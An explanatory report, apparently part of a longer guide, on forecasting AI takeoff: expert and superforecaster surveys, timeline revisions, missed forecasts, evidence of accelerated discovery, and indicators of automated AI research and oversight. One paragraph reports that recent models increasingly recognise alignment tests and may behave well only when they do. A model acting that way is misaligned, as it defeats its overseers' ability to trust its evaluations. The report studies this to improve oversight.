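METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. They asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters about a large speed-up in AI progress. The experts had done technical AI research or had experience forecasting AI, and one held a doctorate in computer science. The superforecasters were generalists with excellent forecasting records, such as finishing in the top 2 per cent of a tournament run by a US intelligence agency.

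Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This measure compares two models by how much more compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Six years of growth in two is a progress multiplier of 3. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Both groups thought that the supply of compute was unlikely to accelerate much and that improvements made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

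This threshold is hard to convert into ECI points. The index rose by roughly 7.5 points a year before 2024, and three times that is 22.5, the lower limit of the sample question. But Anthropic once estimated that effective compute grew 35-fold a year in the same period. At 6.5 points per unit on a natural-log scale, that would be about 23 points a year, or 69 when tripled. On either conversion, a threefold pace falls inside the moderate band, so the 20 per cent is not a probability of a runaway.

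The groups' forecasts moved closer together when METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5, probably because they already expected this result or considered it irrelevant. Neither group gave much weight to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research engineering tasks, since many of them expected models to master it by 2027. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. So the groups disagree partly about how capable AI will become, which longer tests can settle, and partly about whether that ability would speed up research.

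The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probabilities were all above 18 per cent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 per cent. A gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration.

The survey had only eighteen participants, and METR warns that some of the medians are fragile because individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also answered before Anthropic's scores began to rise faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites the survey, which suggests that little other evidence was available.

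The outcome will be only weak evidence about which group judged better. If the acceleration happens, the evidence favours the experts by 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the superforecasters by 92 to 80, or 1.15 to 1.

### Forecasts from 2026

FRI surveyed another panel in April and May 2026 and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median forecast was an 80 per cent probability that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

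The AI Futures Project gives much earlier dates for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. In April 2026, Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot experts, 2025 | Threefold pace for two years, before 2029 | 20% | None |
| Pilot superforecasters, 2025 | The same | 8% | None |
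| FRI experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| FRI superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland, April 2026 | The same | Mid-2030 | The same |

The difference between the forecast events doesn't explain a gap of two decades. The AI Futures Project also forecasts AI that matches or beats the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work, if anything a harder standard than FRI's. If such AI follows the automated coder by 18 months, as it does on the path Gan uses, Kokotajlo's date for it would be around the end of 2029. The two sides probably disagree about how strongly AI research speeds itself up and about how well skill at research carries over to other occupations.

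Kokotajlo revised his forecast partly because METR had published a new version of its time horizons and recent models continued the fast trend. He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he also reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from 3 years to 1 year. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, which at 4 months each brings the date forward by about six months. It is a judgement about what the work requires, and a reader who doesn't share it would add the six months back.

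A moderate forecast is compatible with much of this table. An automated coder could arrive in mid-2028 during a moderate takeoff, as long as people still chose the experiments and checked the results.

### Forecasts that missed

Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old pace. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that acceleration, AI alone sped up progress by 1.72 times, and the increase over the old pace was between two and five times what Greenblatt had expected. Toby Ord's reading of the scores gives 1.4 times instead of 1.9, which by the same calculation puts AI's contribution at 1.32 times, close to Greenblatt's upper figure. Greenblatt still calls METR's report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, according to 80,000 Hours.

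The formula for a settled pace shows how much of that revision the measurement supports. Greenblatt's range corresponds to an L of 0.13 to 0.23, compared with 0.42 for METR's estimate. If L rises by 0.1 a year, research reaches a tenfold pace in 7.2 years starting from 0.18, the midpoint of Greenblatt's range, and in 4.8 years starting from 0.42. If L rises by 0.5 a year, those times are 1.4 years and 1 year. Someone who now expects superintelligence within two years must therefore also believe that L is rising quickly, and there is little public evidence for that.

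*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has by contrast proved too fast so far. In its darker ending, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 and people have lost any real chance of controlling their future. The AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and, by April 2026, judged that events were moving at roughly 65 per cent of its pace. If that ratio applied throughout, the end of 2027 in the scenario would correspond to spring 2029. This assessment calls for some caution because the graders had helped to write the scenario, though they did find their own forecast too fast.

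However, *AI 2027* may have underestimated the speed of research. It forecasts the speed-up that METR measured, but not until early 2027, a few months after METR found it. Both results can be true, because the grading covered many kinds of event in 2025, while METR measured one quantity at one company in 2026.

| Forecast | Expected | Later evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, speed-up in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | 1.9 times, or 1.4 on Ord's reading | Too slow |
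| *AI 2027*, events of 2025 | The scenario's own pace | About 65% of that pace | Too fast |
| *AI 2027*, date of a doubled research pace | Early 2027 | October 2026 | Slightly too slow |
| Kokotajlo, doubling time of time horizons | 5.5 months | About 4 months | Too slow |

These misses don't show a consistent bias, so shifting every date in one direction to correct for them would make some forecasts worse. They also show that a forecaster who gets the general pace of events right can't be relied on to get a particular quantity right. There are too few misses to rank forecasters. The range of 1.15 to 1.3 was probably too narrow for something nobody had measured well, and the next forecast should use a wider one.

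The revisions are also not independent. Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. He and Greenblatt work in the same field and responded to the same report, so a forecaster who has already taken METR's estimate into account should adjust only a little more because they changed their minds. Shlegeris's forecast does have a short deadline, so people can score it by late 2027.

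Forecasters can also test a method on past data. Epoch AI left some data out when it fitted its curves, then compared how well each curve predicted the missing part. This exposes curves that match old data only because they have many adjustable numbers. Passing such a test is evidence about a trend only while the trend's causes stay the same. A line fitted to Anthropic's scores before October 2025 would have passed and then missed the bend that followed.

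### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should arrive faster. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for this in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). They plotted public records from several fields and checked whether the slopes became steeper around January 2026.

The clearest change was in the number of disclosed software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The maintainers of cURL, a tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. Excluding low-severity ones, the number rose from 2 to 14. Disclosures for OpenSSL, an encryption library, rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and AI demonstrably found 18 of the 39. The security company Vulncheck counted 45 per cent more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only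 10 per cent more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years, so this gap may narrow.

Progress in mathematics is harder to judge. Researchers submitted 743 combinatorics papers to a large open archive in July 2026, compared with 377 in January, but the increase may not reflect faster growth in knowledge. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) examined papers from the same archive and found no sign that individual papers contained more figures, tables or theorems. In 2026, AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions. METR calls this weak evidence of acceleration, and the lists are short enough that years can pass between solutions.

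METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for a takeoff. It tracked seven records, including the training time for NanoGPT, the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the theoretical limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. AI had contributed to two of them but had not clearly sped up progress in either. Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year on the chess rating scale since 2013, and its developers have credited a language model in only one change to its main code.

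METR was puzzled, because another team had reported in January that a simple model using very little computing power beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems it tried. Secrecy is one possible explanation. Companies announce some internal gains, such as Google DeepMind's 1 per cent cut in the training time of its Gemini models, but they have good reason to keep larger ones secret. Anthropic also limits how much Claude Fable 5 helps with requests aimed at building frontier models, so an outsider competing to train NanoGPT quickly may have a worse assistant than Anthropic's staff.

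People may have found more vulnerabilities mainly because they spent far more on looking for them. If so, progress in algorithms could also speed up wherever someone spends as heavily, and AI companies have the money and the motive to do it. But if better algorithms are simply harder for AI to find than security flaws, the feedback loop is weaker than the progress in cybersecurity suggests. We can't tell from the public record which explanation is right. AI agents also collected the data, and METR expects that some mistakes remain despite its checks.

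### Indicators to watch

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Some measure ability, for example through AI's scores on research tasks or through trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams. Others record how many researchers a company has, how they spend their time, how the company divides its compute, and which actions AI may take without approval. Several are meant to reveal an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

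Cunningham and colleagues want numbers for estimating the loop itself. Their method needs the growth of research effort, which is an average weighted by spending:

growth of research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth rate) over people, experiments and AI researchers

Suppose that in one year a company's staff doubles, its compute for experiments triples, the compute that runs its AI researchers grows tenfold, and its algorithmic efficiency triples. Growth rates are in natural logarithms.

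| Share of spending: people / experiments / AI researchers | Growth of effort | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| 30% / 60% / 10% | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 20% / 50% / 30% | 1.38 | 0.8 |

The two rows describe the same year of progress, but r falls from 1 to 0.8 because AI researchers take a larger share of the budget. L does not necessarily fall too, because a larger share for AI researchers also means better AI adds more to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this share, along with the training compute of models since 2024, total research spending with a suitable price index, and staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers.

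The table lists the indicators that would do most to change a forecast of a moderate takeoff.

| Indicator | Reading that favours a faster course | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of internal models | Each new model adds more points a month than the last | One unusually large training run |
| Spending on AI researchers | Its share rises while the results per dollar hold up | The company has spare chips |
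| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises while staff numbers stop growing | Chips have become dearer |
| Human interventions per agent task | They fall while faults in finished work stay rare | Agents are doing easier tasks |
| Algorithmic efficiency | It rises faster while compute for experiments grows steadily | One large discovery |

Intervention rates need the most care to interpret. People may step in less often because the agents make fewer mistakes, in which case research can go faster with the same supervision, or because they have stopped looking, in which case the takeoff is no longer moderate. A company can tell which is happening if it also counts the defects that reach finished work and records how closely anyone reviewed that work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues rate this count as the most laborious of their oversight metrics. Time records and lists of what AI may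 do without permission are easier to start with.

Tests for misbehaviour are becoming less useful as indicators. In November 2026, METR reported that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from ability tests, often because the test environment looks fake. A good result may therefore show only that the model behaves well when it recognises a test.

There is no agreement on which measured values should lead to action. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic has published figures on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to intervene, but has not proposed levels at which these figures would trigger limits. A forecaster can do better by writing down in advance how much each result would change the forecast.

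### A worked revision

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A forecaster starts with probabilities of 30 per cent for a runaway, 45 per cent for a moderate course and 25 per cent for a slow one, which are close to the simulated results. Progress then runs at three times the baseline for six months, raising the best ECI score by 22.5 points. The forecaster had estimated beforehand how likely this was on each course. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each course's starting probability by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the new probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

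| Course | Before | Likelihood of such a half-year | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 30% | 0.6 | 0.18 | 59% |
| Moderate | 45% | 0.25 | 0.1125 | 37% |
| Slow | 25% | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 4% |

A half-year at a threefold pace is within the moderate band, but it raises the probability of a runaway because such a pace would be more common if a runaway were on its way. The probability of the slow course falls almost to zero, since that course would rarely produce such a half-year.

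The likelihoods are judgements, and they affect the result as much as the data do. If the half-year had a likelihood of 0.4 on the moderate course instead of 0.25, runaway and moderate would tie at 48 per cent each. If the rise came mostly from one very large training run, which could happen on any course, likelihoods of 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 would be more reasonable, and the result would be 39 per cent runaway, 44 per cent moderate and 16 per cent slow. Ord makes this kind of objection to METR's estimate, accepting the scores but disputing how strongly they favour one course over another.

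Results from a second half-year can reverse much of the update from the first. If the pace drops back to 1.5 times the baseline, and the likelihoods of that result are 0.1 under runaway, 0.5 under moderate and 0.3 under slow takeoff, the forecaster's probabilities move from the table's 59, 37 and 4 per cent to 23, 72 and 5 per cent, respectively.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence twice. A forecaster might revise after seeing the scores, then revise again by the same amount after reading that the scores had alarmed several experts. The second revision would raise the probability of a runaway from 59 to 79 per cent with no new information about AI.

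### Evidence inside the companies

Most of the useful data exists only inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, records of code changes and analyses of the research process. Public information comes largely from researchers at these companies, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution.

Outside reviewers see more evidence than the public does, but they can't share all of it. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists another private document, which contained an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, and details of the staff survey. In May, METR had concluded that the risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Readers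 could not assess all the evidence for METR's conclusion, and the same problem returned in November on a larger scale.

In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan, Winter and colleagues find that reporting rules in existing law either don't adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give officials and outside auditors standard reports on three subjects. The first is what limits progress, including how a company divides its research spending. The second is how much of the research AI does and how fast efficiency is rising. The third is oversight, including where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions and any incidents involving internal systems. They also suggest testing new models independently before companies use them internally, and placing auditors inside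 companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants.

The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorses this as a quicker remedy for the missing evidence on the company. A subpoena could give legislators the unredacted METR report without a new law.

Anthropic's fear of helping rivals go faster is a good reason to withhold what works in training, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of interventions or the share of money spent on AI researchers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose reporting the more sensitive metrics confidentially to governments, and perhaps publishing them only as industry totals.

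Publishing only totals would protect companies but give forecasters less information. If one company runs at four times its old pace and three others haven't sped up at all, the average is 1.75, which looks like a mild acceleration everywhere. With so few frontier companies, each could also subtract its own figures from the total and learn a lot about its rivals. A regulator could avoid both problems by publishing a range for the fastest company, such as 1.5 to 3 times its earlier pace, without naming the company. Forecasters could score a question against that range if an auditor had checked the figures and every report used the same baseline.
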